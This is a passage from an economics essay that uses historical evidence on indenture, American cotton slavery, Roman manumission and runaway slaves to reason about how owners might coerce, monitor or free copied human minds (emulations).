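Here is an invented example of how this could happen. Suppose a year is worth 10 to a worker if he takes an ordinary loan and repays it, 6 if he takes a loan that binds him to a landlord, and 2 if nobody will lend to him. If he fails to repay an ordinary loan, he gains an extra 3 this year but cannot get another ordinary loan next year. He gives next year half the weight of this year.

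When bonded loans are legal, defaulting leaves the borrower with 6 next year instead of 10, a loss he counts as 2. He gains 3 by defaulting, so he would default. The ordinary lender expects this and refuses him, and he ends up bound to the landlord. When bonded loans are illegal, defaulting would leave him with 2 instead of 10, a loss he counts as 4. That is more than the 3 he would gain, so he would repay, and the lender is willing to lend.

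| | Bonded loans legal | Bonded loans banned |
|---|---|---|
| Another lender is available | 6 | 10 |
| No other lender is available | 6 | 2 |

So the ban makes the worker much better off if another lender will step in and much worse off if not. Each historical case seems to fit one of the two rows, though none is a clean test. For a poor German migrant in 1780, the buyer of his contract was often the only person who would pay his fare, and a ban would probably have kept him at home. European indenture faded when migrants could pay their fares in other ways. India outlawed bonded labor and canceled bonded debts in 1976, and Pakistan passed a similar law in 1992, but debt bondage survives in both countries. One reason is weak enforcement. Another is probably that canceling a debt does not provide a new lender the next time someone falls ill.

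The evidence on punishment for breaking a contract is better. In 1875 Britain stopped prosecuting workers for leaving their jobs, and Naidu and Yuchtman found that wages then rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more of them. Most of these workers did not depend on their employers for loans, so the result supports removing coercion from contracts but does not show that other lenders would appear.

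### Contracts that copies would have to serve

A copy would have no passage to pay for, but it could owe rent for its hardware or a share of the cost of training the mind it was copied from. Nobody has studied contracts like these. What follows is reasoning from the historical cases, with invented figures, apart from three points taken from Hanson.

A $1 million training cost split among a million copies leaves each owing $1, but if there is work for only ten copies, each owes $100,000. At 5 percent interest, a copy earning 50 cents a day above its costs could never pay off a debt larger than about $3,650. A copy earning $50 a day above its costs could repay $100,000 in about six and a half years, a little longer than most indentures. Training debt would therefore matter mainly for copies with rare skills, and it would trap them if their wages fell.

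Hardware rent could trap any copy in debt. If a copy's rent is $10 a day and it has no work for a month, it owes $300. Repaying that at 50 cents a day takes more than a year and a half. A host who sets the rent and keeps the accounts could also add charges, as a kiln owner can.

Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that an emulation short of money could run more slowly and stay free. Since a slower copy needs less hardware, this would prevent some of the distress that made people sell themselves in famines. Slowing down would help less with an existing debt, because a copy that runs at half speed earns half as much above its costs while interest builds up at the same rate.

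Barzel's argument suggests that lenders might not need to own copies. A copy cannot easily hide its work from the host that runs it, so an ordinary loan should be cheap to police, and Hanson thinks debt would usually be enough. But the host's control over the copy also makes bondage cheap to enforce.

A copy would remember signing a contract that the original signed before being copied. An English servant who signed for four years had to serve the four years himself, so he had good reason to refuse a bad contract, and merchants had to offer shorter terms to servants going to the West Indies. An original who signs for a thousand copies might serve none of the time. If an employer paid $200 for each copy's five years, the original would collect $200,000 and the copies would do the work. This is closer to a parent selling a child than to a servant selling himself, although a copy, unlike the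 child, would remember agreeing.

The original is more likely to bargain well for the copies if they expect to be one of them. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the person who signs would have no life outside the copies and would have strong reason to care about the terms. Once emulations exist, an emulation could sign, make copies and go on living separately, so it would have less reason to care about them.

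A fixed term would also protect copies less than it protected servants. When a servant's four years ended, the planter had to pay about £9 for another. An employer of copies could save the template on the day of signing and, whenever a term ran out, start a new copy that owed the full five years. A single term for all copies, counted from the date of signing, would prevent this. Each copy would also need something like freedom dues, enough to rent hardware until it found work. Otherwise it might have to borrow from its old employer on the day it became free.

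## Measuring and driving effort on American cotton plantations

A planter who bought a slave gained a legal right to everything the slave produced, but he still had to find out how much the slave could do and make him do it. Barzel calls the cost of this "policing" and argues that it explains much of how owners treated slaves.

### Hidden ability

An owner who wants the most output after paying for food has to guess how much a slave can do. If he guesses too high, the slave may break down, and both lose. If he guesses too low, he loses output and the slave gets an easier day. Slaves therefore had good reason to seem weaker or clumsier than they were.

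The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who toured the South in the 1850s, heard of such a case from the executor of an estate. The executor thought that one of the estate's slaves, a clever man, should have earned $150 a year in wages, but in one year he earned $18 and his medical care cost $45. The executor then offered to free him for about $400, as Olmsted remembered it. The man, whom the estate had been unable to get to use his ability, worked extra hours in a tobacco factory, got some help from a free brother in Philadelphia, and soon paid.

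Barzel later generalized this point in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (1989). Anything a person owns has many attributes, and the owner controls only those he can measure and guard at a reasonable cost. Other people can take the rest. A slave was best placed to take his own unmeasured attributes, so if his owner underestimated his strength, the slave in effect kept the part the owner did not know about.

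Owners also spent money to control what slaves consumed. They handed out food and clothing instead of cash. Barzel thinks they did this because a slave would have spent cash on what he liked, while the owner wanted him to have what kept him productive. Some planters gave out rations on Wednesdays so that slaves could not trade them for whiskey on Sundays. One manager sold his slaves flour below cost and offered local liquor sellers far more than their land was worth if they would move away.

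### One quota for everyone

If an owner tries to match each slave's quota to his strength, slaves who know that their quotas depend on how much they have shown they can pick will hide some of their strength. No one can lower his own quota by pretending to be weaker when custom sets the same quota for everyone. Suppose three pickers can gather 70, 100 and 150 pounds of cotton a day without harming their health.

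| How the owner sets quotas | Pounds a day from all three |
|---|---|
| A separate quota for each, with ability known | 320 |
| A separate quota for each, when the stronger two pass for weak | 210 |
| A quota of 100 pounds for everyone | 300 |

With a uniform quota, the owner earns almost as much as he would if he knew how much each slave could pick. The strongest picker finishes early and is free for the rest of the day. The weakest has to work beyond his strength every day, because if the owner excused him, the others would have a reason to fall short too. Barzel concludes that an owner who cared only about money might sometimes work a slave to death, even though the slave was valuable property. An owner would not have this reason to overwork a machine, because a machine cannot pretend to be weak.

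Some of what Olmsted saw fits this account. On plantations that used daily quotas, the quickest hands had often finished by two in the afternoon. Owners reduced the losses from uniform quotas by grading people as quarter, half, three-quarter or full hands. On large Mississippi plantations the workers were mostly tall, sinewy young men, which Barzel takes as a sign that planters wanted hands of similar ability. He admits that this evidence is thin. Planters may have wanted young men simply because they were strong, and owners also worked people to death where replacements were cheap.

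### Watching the work or checking the result

In the coastal lowlands of South Carolina and Georgia, planters mostly used the task system. Each slave had to finish a set amount of work, such as hoeing a marked plot of rice, and could then tend a garden or help relatives. Under the gang system, which was more common inland, groups worked at a common pace under a driver (a foreman who was usually a slave himself) until the day ended. Under the task system, a master could check the work once, for both completion and quality, while a gang needed constant watching.

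Olmsted described a rice plantation where women normally burned off weeds by the task. After heavy rain made some parts of the field harder to burn than others, the owner had them work by the day under a driver instead. They covered no more than a quarter of the usual ground. He accused them of laziness, but the wet ground had also slowed them, so he could not know how much of the shortfall was their doing. Elsewhere Olmsted saw field hands stop work whenever the overseer rode to the far end of the line. Barzel suggests that visitors disagreed about whether slaves were hardworking or lazy because they had seen different kinds of supervision.

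### Were slave plantations more efficient?

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Engerman reported that Southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free Southern farms, and that plantations in the newer Southern states were 53 percent more efficient than free Northern farms. They measured efficiency by total factor productivity, which is the value of a farm's output divided by a weighted combination of its labor, land and capital.

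They attributed much of the difference to gangs. Fogel later wrote that slaves in gangs worked fewer hours than free farmers but much harder per hour, and compared the gang to an assembly line.

The index measured labor mainly by counting workers, so any extra effort appears as efficiency. Labor had a weight of 0.58 in the index. If slaves did all the labor on a farm and each did 50 percent more work than a free worker, this alone would make the farm look about 27 percent more efficient. Each slave would have to do about twice as much work as a free worker to produce the 53 percent difference.

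Barzel used the same reasoning to explain why large plantations looked more efficient than small ones. He assumed, arbitrarily, that slaves worked twice as hard as free people. This would raise measured efficiency by 6 percent on farms with ten people or fewer, where slaves were 11 percent of the workers, and by 47 percent on plantations with more than a hundred people, nearly all of them slaves. Large plantations could therefore have looked more efficient because their owners could force a larger share of the workers to work hard.

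The economists Paul David and Peter Temin also pointed out that the comparison valued crops at market prices, so a Southern farm could look efficient because it could grow cotton and a Northern farm could not. Gavin Wright argued that the census Fogel and Engerman relied on had recorded an unusually large cotton crop, which sold well because demand was strong. Sutch describes the dispute as a civil war among the economists who studied slavery with statistics. Barzel did not think the critics had won, because none of them had recalculated the index to show that the result would reverse.

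Location probably explains part of the 53 percent. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that by 1840 a cotton worker in the newer states produced twice as much as one in the old seaboard states (*Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, 2010). Slavery existed in both regions, so it cannot explain the gap.

Some of the advantage was probably still real, in that owners got more work out of enslaved people than anyone could have hired them to do. Fogel and Engerman found no large Southern farms that ran on free wage labor. One owner told Olmsted that he could not drive white men because they would not stand for it.

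### What the picking books recorded

Picking took more labor than any other job on most cotton plantations, and it was the easiest to measure. The overseer weighed what each person had picked and wrote the weight beside their name. Planters could buy books ruled for these records by the 1810s, and in 1847 the nurseryman Thomas Affleck published a popular version.

Owners also used the books to check on overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson learned that his Tennessee plantation had picked at most 120,000 pounds of cotton, when he had expected at least 180,000. He told his son to have the overseer record every hand's daily picking.

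In the 1830s a Mississippi doctor, J. W. Monett, wrote that after the weighing the overseer called out each person who had brought in less cotton than usual and listened to the excuse. If it did not satisfy him, he gave the person ten, twenty or fifty lashes. Because the standard was each picker's own usual weight, a good day could make later days harder. By Barzel's reasoning, pickers would therefore have held back, but it is impossible to tell from the books whether they did.

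Comparisons with other plantations would not have helped an owner much either. In the 1850s and early 1860s, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of average picking across plantations was about 40 percent of the mean. A low weight could mean low effort, poor soil or the wrong seed.

### Whips, seeds and faster picking

Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, collected 704,800 daily weights of picked cotton from 142 plantations. On farms that grew upland cotton, the main American type, the average picker gathered 28 pounds a day in 1801 and 114 in 1862. The rate still more than tripled after adjustment for crew size, the sex of the pickers, the season and the region.

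Nobody disputes that planters whipped people for picking too little. The historian Edward Baptist argued that increasingly systematic torture was the main reason picking got faster. According to the Los Angeles Times review *‘The Half Has Never Been Told’ looks at the economics of slavery* (2014), his book describes the plantation as a kind of factory that used "calibrated pain" to make people beat the previous day's total. Olmstead and Rhode think most of the increase in picking speed came from new varieties of cotton.

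In the 1820s and 1830s planters began planting large-bolled cotton that breeders had developed from Mexican plants. The bigger bolls, and the clustered bolls of some later varieties, let a picker gather more with each movement. Planters paid a lot for promising seed. Ordinary seed sold for about 25 cents a bushel, but a variety called Banana first sold for $100.

Olmstead and Rhode also tested other explanations. Gang labor could not have caused the rise in picking, because people picked individually. Larger crews did pick more per person, but this link disappeared when they compared each plantation only with itself in other years. The move west to better land explains part of the rise, but picking on the same plantations still grew by almost 1.9 percent a year.

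They tested whether planters had become better at driving people by looking at Sea Island cotton, a long-fibered type grown along the coast. Better driving should have sped up picking there too, but the rate barely changed. Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, replied that coastal planters used the task system, in which custom and the slaves' resistance kept daily tasks nearly constant. Inland, pickers had to keep working until dark, and anyone who beat a quota got a higher one. If he is right, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of the labor system.

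This is a fair objection, although custom did not restrain every coastal planter. In 1858 John Fripp of South Carolina whipped nearly all his pickers for doing no more than a task a day. The Sea Island evidence also comes from only 12 plantations, so it only weakly supports either side.

Comparisons within a single plantation avoid the problem. In 1847, slaves on the Stirling plantation in Louisiana picked a cotton variety called Mastodon on 4 of 86 picking days. Olmstead and Rhode compared the same 58 people on different days, allowing for the time of season, and found that they picked 32 percent faster on the Mastodon days. The overseer had not changed, but four days is a small sample, and the Mastodon field may have had an unusually heavy crop.

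Records from Oakland, another Louisiana plantation, continue past the end of slavery. In the Octobers of the 1810s, before Mexican cotton arrived, slaves there picked an average of 74 pounds a day. On two October days in 1866, twenty freed people averaged 157 pounds. The sample is tiny, but fear of an owner's whip can hardly explain why free people picked about twice as much a day as slaves had.

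The sociologist John Clegg also objected that Baptist gives no direct evidence that planters improved their methods of coercion or that pickers taught one another faster techniques. Overseers already had whips and picking books at the start of the century. Whipping also did not always make people pick faster. Solomon Northup, a free New Yorker whom kidnappers sold into slavery, remained a slow picker despite repeated whippings, and his owner eventually gave him other work.

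Baptist complains that his critics dismiss former slaves' testimony as anecdote while trusting the owners' records. He is right that the records leave out much of how owners got their cotton. Better seeds made cotton easier to pick, which would have let a free worker earn more or go home earlier, but a slave had to keep picking until dark, and his owner could raise the quota. The seeds probably account for most of the increase in picking, while force ensured that the owner got the benefit.

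### When pain pays

Owners whipped field hands but often rewarded craftsmen. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) explains this by the kind of work. He argues that pain and close supervision can be profitable in effort-intensive jobs, where the result depends mainly on how hard the person works, while ordinary rewards do better in care-intensive jobs, where the result depends more on attention and judgment.

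He gives a psychological reason. Fear and anger raise a person's arousal, which helps with heavy physical work but hurts concentration. He cites a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Historians have since questioned that figure, but most people know from experience that fear makes delicate tasks like threading a needle harder.

A resentful worker can also damage whatever he works with. Fenoaltea estimated that a slave on a cotton plantation worked with about $200 of property that careless or hostile handling could ruin, such as animals, tools and buildings, or about a quarter of an average slave's price. A slave in a Roman vineyard looked after about three acres of vines, which had cost roughly five times his own price to plant. A vineyard owner who whipped his slaves therefore risked far more than a cotton planter who did the same.

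The pattern also appears within mining. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, but the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. Slaves who mined gold in the Chocó region of Colombia seem to be an exception, because many gained their freedom. Fenoaltea points out that they separated gold from loose deposits, which takes care, instead of digging it out of rock.

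Cotton picking fits the distinction less neatly. It took nimble fingers and attention, since leaves and dirt lowered the value of the crop. An overseer could see dirt by looking into a basket, so owners whipped people for "trashy" picking as well as for light baskets. Punishment can therefore enforce some kinds of care if someone can easily check the work. An owner could not easily tell that a slave had pruned a vine badly, at least until the next harvest.

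In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) models which workers an employer would hurt. The contract sets a wage for success and a punishment for failure, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky later built on this kind of contract. Chwe concludes that employers hurt workers who have bad alternatives.

In an invented example, a worker succeeds 90% of the time if he tries hard and 50% of the time if he does not, and trying hard makes him worse off by 2 units. Because effort raises his chance of success by 40 percentage points, he will try only if success leaves him at least 5 units better off than failure. The employer can create this gap with a wage, a beating or both, but the arrangement must leave the worker at least as well off as refusing it would.

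| What the worker gets if he refuses | Wage for success | Severity of beating for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −2.5 | 0 | 5 |

The employer has to motivate the first worker with wages alone, because any threat of a beating would drive him away unless the pay rose to make up for it. The last worker has nowhere better to go, so the employer can pay him nothing and rely on the threat of beatings. Even when he tries hard, he fails one time in ten, so he is still sometimes beaten for bad luck.

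Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the Industrial Revolution beat child workers but not adults. Children had few ways to leave, while an adult could usually find another job. He also warns about the dangers of modeling such behavior as rational choice. The model can explain when whipping would have been profitable, but some owners may have whipped people because they enjoyed it, as Adam Smith suspected.

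### What a log of a copy's work would reveal

An owner of emulations would have far better records than Affleck's ruled pages. He could log when a copy ran, how fast, and everything it read and wrote. Because the logging would be constant, a copy could not stop work unseen, as a slave could when the overseer rode away. Where a program could check the result, as with copying figures or sorting documents, the owner would know exactly how much the copy had done and how well. In Barzel's terms, he could measure more of the copy's attributes and so take more of what a slave used to keep.

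But a log would record only what a copy had done, and the copy's owner would also want to know how much it could have done. If fast work today raised tomorrow's target, a copy would have the same reason to hold back as a cotton picker had. The owner could test many copies under different conditions, but they might all hide their ability.

In principle he could also record every simulated neuron, but that would not help much unless someone knew how to interpret the record. The makers of an emulation could copy a brain without understanding how it produced a thought. They might have a complete recording of a copy at work and still be unable to tell whether it was concentrating on a contract or pretending to.

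Judgment would be the hardest thing to check. A physician's mistake may go unnoticed for years, and a lawyer who misses an argument may never learn that it was there. Fenoaltea's point about fear should also apply to emulations, because they would have human minds. Threats might make an emulation type faster, but they would probably also make it worse at practicing medicine.

Ordinary software could probably do much of the work that is easy to score, so an owner might want copies mainly for work that is hard to score. If a copied radiologist noticed a faint shadow on a scan and said nothing, the owner would receive the same report as if the copy had missed it.

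## Skilled slaves, savings and manumission in Rome

Roman masters could not easily check the work of the slaves who kept their accounts, ran their shops and managed their estates. If an estate lost money, its owner might never learn whether the manager had been careless or unlucky. Many masters let such slaves keep part of what they earned, even though the law allowed masters to take everything a slave produced. They also later freed many of these slaves, a practice called manumission. Their reasons for doing so might not apply to owners of copied minds.

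### Money that a slave managed but did not own

Some skilled slaves were captives from the Greek-speaking cities of the eastern Mediterranean. Others grew up in slavery, and their masters had them educated because an educated slave was worth more. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (Temin 2001) mentions that Cato the Elder trained slaves for a year and then sold them. In Virginia in 1848, by contrast, a white person who held a class to teach black people to read could go to jail for up to six months.

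Slaves also made convenient business agents. The jurist Gaius wrote that whatever a slave acquired, he acquired for his master, so a master owned a cargo of oil as soon as his slave bought it. Roman law was slower to give free agents the same powers.

A master could let a slave manage a fund called the peculium, which might include money, goods and other slaves. Legally it belonged to the master, but the slave could trade with it, add to it and offer it as the price of his freedom. Temin writes that a slave kept his peculium if his master sold or freed him. Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, stresses that a master could have taken it at any time instead of accepting it as payment for freedom. The two accounts are compatible if most masters chose not to take it, since doing so would have discouraged their other slaves from saving.

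### How often masters freed their slaves

Temin argues that the hope of freedom made Roman slaves cooperate with their owners and work much as free laborers did. Freed slaves became Roman citizens, and their later children were born free and faced little or no stigma. The reward motivated slaves only because masters gave it to some and withheld it from others. Temin thinks the emperor Augustus preserved this effect by limiting the share of their slaves that owners could free in their wills, since owners then had to choose whom to free.

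Nobody has a count of Roman manumissions. In a 1997 study of where Rome's slaves came from, the historian Walter Scheidel assumed that masters freed 10 percent of their slaves every five years from the age of 25. Temin compares this with American rates, which come from records. The last column shows what each rate would mean for a slave who survived another twenty years.

| Place | Rate of manumission | Freed within twenty years |
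|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Empire (assumed) | 10 percent every five years | 34 percent |
| Louisiana, early 1800s | about 1 percent every five years | 4 percent |
| United States, 1850 | 0.45 per thousand a year | just under 1 percent |

Even if Scheidel's figure were several times too high, Rome would still have freed slaves far more often than the United States did. But his figure covers all slaves, and the evidence for frequent manumission comes mainly from cities. Many tombstones name the dead as freedmen, and Temin thinks freedmen were proud to have earned their freedom. Those who prospered were also the most likely to be able to afford a tombstone, and tombstones cannot show how many slaves died without being freed.

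Legal texts suggest that people moved between slavery and freedom fairly often. One settles the status of a child whose mother conceived as a slave, was freed, and was enslaved again before giving birth. Surviving census returns from Roman Egypt list no male slaves over 32, which Temin takes as a sign of widespread manumission. The returns cover few slaves, though, and some of the missing men may have run away or been sold elsewhere.

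Temin goes further and claims that slaves and free workers belonged to a single labor market. He defines a labor market by two conditions: workers can change jobs or places, and their pay roughly reflects what they produce. The peculium partly meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because a slave could not quit. Temin cites the poet Horace, who took the manager of his country estate from a household in the city, as a sign that slaves changed jobs easily. But this shows only that a master could move a slave, which American planters also did.

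Other historians put more weight on force. Keith Bradley described manumission as bribery and social manipulation, and Temin accepts that unskilled rural slaves may have lived much as American slaves did. By the usual estimates, at most a quarter of Italy's slaves lived in the city of Rome. Temin's argument is therefore most convincing for educated slaves in cities, who are also the best comparison for emulations that do skilled work.

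### Why a master would pay

Dari-Mattiacci considers several other reasons for rewarding slaves and finds each incomplete. Kindness does not explain why masters favored educated slaves, and neither does fear of rebellion, since educated slaves were the least likely to revolt. A master who wanted to show off his wealth could have given gifts unrelated to work. A master who wanted loyal freedmen as business and political supporters did not need to make some of them richer than senators.

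His own explanation is that masters could not observe effort. When a task is simple, a master can threaten punishment without having to carry it out, as long as the slave obeys. When results depend partly on luck, the threat has to be more severe to have the same effect, and the master often punishes a slave who did his best. Punishment can also ruin a slave who was expensive to buy or train.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a field hand and a shop manager would each need 10 denarii a year to make working hard worth the trouble. Hard work raises the field hand's chance of a good result from 18 to 98 percent, and the manager's from 40 to 60 percent. The reward or punishment must therefore be worth 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 denarii to the field hand and 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 to the manager. Suppose also that for every denarius' worth of suffering, the master loses half a denarius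 of the field hand's work but 2 denarii of the manager's, because the manager is harder to replace.

| Average yearly cost to the master | Field hand | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding good results | 12.25 | 30 |
| Punishing bad results | 0.13 | 40 |

So the master threatens the field hand and rewards the manager. The manager gets an average of 30 denarii for effort he would have sold for 10, which may help explain why some Roman slaves grew rich. This result also depends on the master caring about the damage punishment does. If punishing the manager cost only as much as punishing the field hand, the yearly cost would be 10 denarii, and the master would beat him too.

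This explanation concerns effort and luck, whereas Fenoaltea held that fear makes careful work worse. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations in the historical record because jobs that need care often have results that are hard to judge.

Dari-Mattiacci also uses his model to explain the rise and decline of the Roman system. From the third century BC, Rome conquered rich and highly urban territories, which supplied educated captives while trade was growing. Later conquests brought in fewer educated people, and from the second century AD plagues and invasions reduced the demand for them. The sequence is plausible, but it is a weak test of the model because so much else changed over six centuries. His later article, *Slavery and Information* (2013), compares Rome with the Atlantic world and finds that there too, slaves had better chances of freedom when their work was harder for masters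 to judge.

Other explanations also fit that pattern. According to a historian quoted by Barzel, domestic servants and craftsmen in the West Indies had better chances of freedom than field slaves because they knew their masters personally and could earn cash. Scheidel (2005) argues that the success of slavery depended on a combination of conditions, including the kind of work, the incentives and the society's values.

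### When a slave is worth more to himself

A slave who wanted to buy his freedom had to offer his owner at least what the owner would lose by freeing him. Barzel's explanation of how a slave could do so depends on the cost of supervision.

Suppose a craftsman driven to his limit produces 60 a year above his upkeep, and interest is 10 percent. (The figures are invented and leave out death and aging.) If supervision costs nothing, the owner keeps all 60, and the craftsman is worth 600 to him. If the craftsman borrowed 600 to buy his freedom, he would owe 60 a year in interest, so he would have to work as hard as before and would never repay the loan.

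Now suppose the owner has to spend 30 a year on supervision. He keeps only 30, so the craftsman is worth 300 to him. A free craftsman needs no supervisor. Even if he worked less hard and could spare only 50 a year, he would repay a loan of 300 in less than ten years. Barzel cites Fogel and Engerman's finding that some skilled American slaves bought their freedom within a decade, and takes this as a sign that they had been expensive to supervise.

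Owners sometimes let a slave find his own work and support himself in return for a fixed yearly fee, which gave them part of this gain without giving up ownership. George Horton, a slave in North Carolina, sold love poems to university students for twenty-five cents each to raise money for his freedom.

The timing of manumission also mattered to an owner. In a 1975 paper, the economist Ronald Findlay derived the most profitable time to free a slave, and *A Microeconomic Analysis of Slavery* groups his work with theories of punishment and supervision costs. An invented example, much simpler than a full model, shows why the best date might be neither early nor late. The owner clears 30 a year by supervising a slave, and more if he promises freedom and the slave believes him. The later the promised date, the less it motivates the slave. Interest is again 10 percent.

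| Freedom promised after | Owner's yearly gain until then | Present value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60 | 227 |
| 10 years | 60 | 369 |
| 15 years | 55 | 418 |
| 20 years | 40 | 341 |
| Never | 30 | 300 |

Here the owner does best by promising freedom after fifteen years, even if the slave pays nothing for it. In Maryland around 1800, owners could make such contracts, binding themselves to free a slave after a set number of years in return for better work, and a special court heard disputes.

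Some owners still refused to sell slaves their freedom on any terms. One reason, according to Barzel, is that a slave who can buy himself at his value to his owner gains by making that value look low. An archdeacon in Barbados complained that slaves misbehaved on purpose to get a low price.

### What freedom cost in Louisiana

Too few Roman prices survive to show how masters and slaves divided the gain. Cole's *Capitalism and Freedom* uses a much better source, a database of documents from Louisiana with about 4,060 records of manumission and 100,000 of slave sales and other transactions. Under Spanish rule, a slave who had the money could sue for freedom, and if slave and master disagreed about the price, assessors set it. After the United States took over in 1803, slaves lost this right.

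Cole compared the prices that slaves or their relatives paid for freedom with the market prices of similar slaves. Under Spanish rule there was no clear difference. Under American rule, freedom cost 17 to 20 percent more than the market price, and the number of manumissions per slave sale fell by about two-thirds. He attributes the higher price to the owner's monopoly on selling a slave his freedom.

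The higher figure is based on only 58 manumissions under American rule. As a check, Cole picked a third of the years at random and treated them as the American period. This produced a premium above 17 percent in 73 of 1,000 trials, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

The records also show that most manumissions were gifts. Cole thinks up to half of these may have been partly rewards for good service. But where he could establish a reason, about 41 percent of the people freed were probably the master's own children. Fewer than one manumission record in fifty lists a skill, so the database is little help in judging whether skilled slaves were freed more often.

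Six American states banned manumission altogether, and others restricted it. Cole points out that these laws would have been unnecessary if owners had found manumission unprofitable. Other slaveholders had reason to object. They thought free black neighbors would unsettle their own slaves, and Barzel adds that a large free black population would have made escape easier. Manumission could therefore be profitable for an individual master even though slaveholders as a group voted against it.

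### Testing a few dozen copies

In a reply to Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that without moral and legal constraints, a self-interested employer would enslave his workers if he could tell how much they were able to do. Copying would let him find out, because he could start a few dozen copies, make their survival depend on how well they performed, and record the results. He could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain unless it performed as well.

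There is a strong argument that owners of copied minds could discover hidden ability more easily than Roman slaveholders could. A Roman who tested a new accountant by threatening his life risked losing the price of an accountant, and the man could still pretend to be slow. An owner who threatened a copy would risk only a few hours of computing time. The copies in a test might all hold back, but each would know that if even one tried harder, it would expose the rest. Pretending to be weak, as cotton pickers did, would therefore become very dangerous for copies.

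Fear would probably make copies worse at careful work such as surgery, so the test would underestimate their ability at it. The owner could correct this by testing other copies with rewards.

In Dari-Mattiacci's account, though, masters were uncertain mainly about effort, and knowing what a worker can do does not show whether he tried this time. In the shop example, even a master who knew that the manager succeeds 60 percent of the time when he tries and 40 percent when he does not would learn little from one bad year. An owner with a hundred copies in a hundred similar shops could learn more. About sixty shops should do well if the copies try and about forty if they do not, and luck would usually shift either number by only about five. He would soon know if the copies were slacking, although he might not know which ones.

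Copying would also undermine the other half of the explanation, the master's fear of damaging a valuable slave, because a damaged copy would be cheap to replace. If punishment cost him only 0.05 denarii for each denarius of suffering, punishing the manager would cost an average of 1 denarius a year, compared with 30 for rewards. Rewards would then be worthwhile for the master only if they improved the work enough to cover the difference. This may be worse for copies than the loss of hidden ability, and Caplan's argument does not depend on it.

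### Knowledge gained after copying

A test of the template would measure only what the mind could do when its owner saved it. A copy that had managed one client's business for a year would know things that none of the tested copies knew. It might have noticed that a supplier was overcharging, or that an employee was about to leave.

The owner could extend Caplan's method to this knowledge. Unlike a Roman master, he could save the experienced copy, start thirty more from the new file, question them separately, and punish any that left out something another had told him. All thirty would remember the same year, so a copy could safely hide something only if the others hid it too.

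But questioning can only bring out what a copy has already noticed. If a copy never bothered to look for an idea, no test score would show that the idea was missing. Temin makes a similar point about the vilicus, the slave who managed a Roman estate. Under threat of punishment, he could blame every loss on bad luck, whereas a share in the gains would encourage him to look for opportunities. Owners of copies would have the same reason to offer a share, at least in jobs where the most valuable work is something nobody thought to ask for.

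Freeing a copied mind would cost its owner less than freeing a slave cost a Roman master. A master who freed his accountant had to find another, but the owner of a copy could save a duplicate first and keep everything it had learned. The duplicate would remember earning its freedom but would still be owned when it was run. A copy that foresaw this might not be motivated by the promise of freedom.

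The copy would also have to believe that its owner would keep his word. Roman slaves could see freedmen running shops in the same street. A copy started today from a two-year-old template would have no memory of anyone being freed in those two years, and would have to rely on the records its owner chose to show it. Slaves in Spanish Louisiana could go to a judge to buy their freedom, and those in Maryland could go to court if an owner broke a promise of freedom. Without similar legal protection, a copy would keep its peculium only as long as its owner found that useful.

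## Runaways and the cost of preventing escape

The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimated that more than 50,000 American slaves ran away every year, though most stayed away for only a few weeks or months. The 1850 census counted 1,011 people who had escaped for good, out of 3.2 million slaves. That is about 3 in 10,000, which makes escape look like a small expense for slaveholders.

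*The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Hummel and Weingast 2006) argues that this average is misleading. A runaway from South Carolina had to cross hundreds of miles of hostile country, while one from Maryland only had to reach Pennsylvania. Delaware, Maryland and Missouri held less than 6 percent of the slaves but accounted for 36 percent of the permanent escapes. Most runaways were also the people owners valued most. Mothers, small children and the old seldom left, and prime-age men made up 70 to 80 percent of the runaways in Franklin and Schweninger's samples.

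### What a chance of escape took off the price

A buyer allows for escape as he does for death, by adding its yearly chance, p, to the interest rate. Suppose a man earns his owner $120 a year after upkeep, interest is 10 percent, and a man who escapes does so before he has earned anything that year. Leaving out death and aging, he is worth $1,200 if he never escapes, and otherwise

price = 120 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.10 + p)

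At a 5 percent chance of escape, the price is 114 ÷ 0.15 = $760, a loss of more than a third. The table applies the formula to Hummel and Weingast's estimates for prime-age men in 1850.

| State | Permanent escapes, all slaves | Estimated yearly chance for a prime-age man | Price of a man otherwise worth $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 26 of 2,290 | 5.7 percent | $722 |
| Maryland | 279 of 90,368 | 1.5 percent | $1,023 |
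| Missouri | 60 of 87,422 | 0.34 percent | $1,156 |
| Virginia | 83 of 472,528 | 0.09 percent | $1,189 |
| South Carolina | 16 of 384,984 | 0.02 percent | $1,197 |

These chances are rough because they are five times the rate for all slaves, which assumes that prime-age men were a fifth of the slaves and made all the escapes. If they made three-quarters of them, Maryland's figure falls to about 1.2 percent. Delaware's figure is based on only 26 escapes. The census probably missed many escapes, though, which would make these estimates too low.

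Hummel and Weingast also use the formula to explain why prime hands usually sold for about 10 percent less in Richmond, Virginia, than in Charleston, South Carolina. But with Virginia's escape rate, the formula gives a gap of only about 1 percent. A 10 percent gap would require about eleven times as many escapes as the census found. Escape was probably a serious cost in Maryland and Delaware and a minor one in most of Virginia.

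Where the risk of escape was high, an owner could afford to spend a good deal on reducing it. If he could cut a man's yearly chance of escape from 5 percent to 1 percent, the man would still be worth $760 even if the yearly income from his work fell from $120 to about $84. So the owner would gain if that reduction cost less than about $35 a year.

### Patrols that other people paid for

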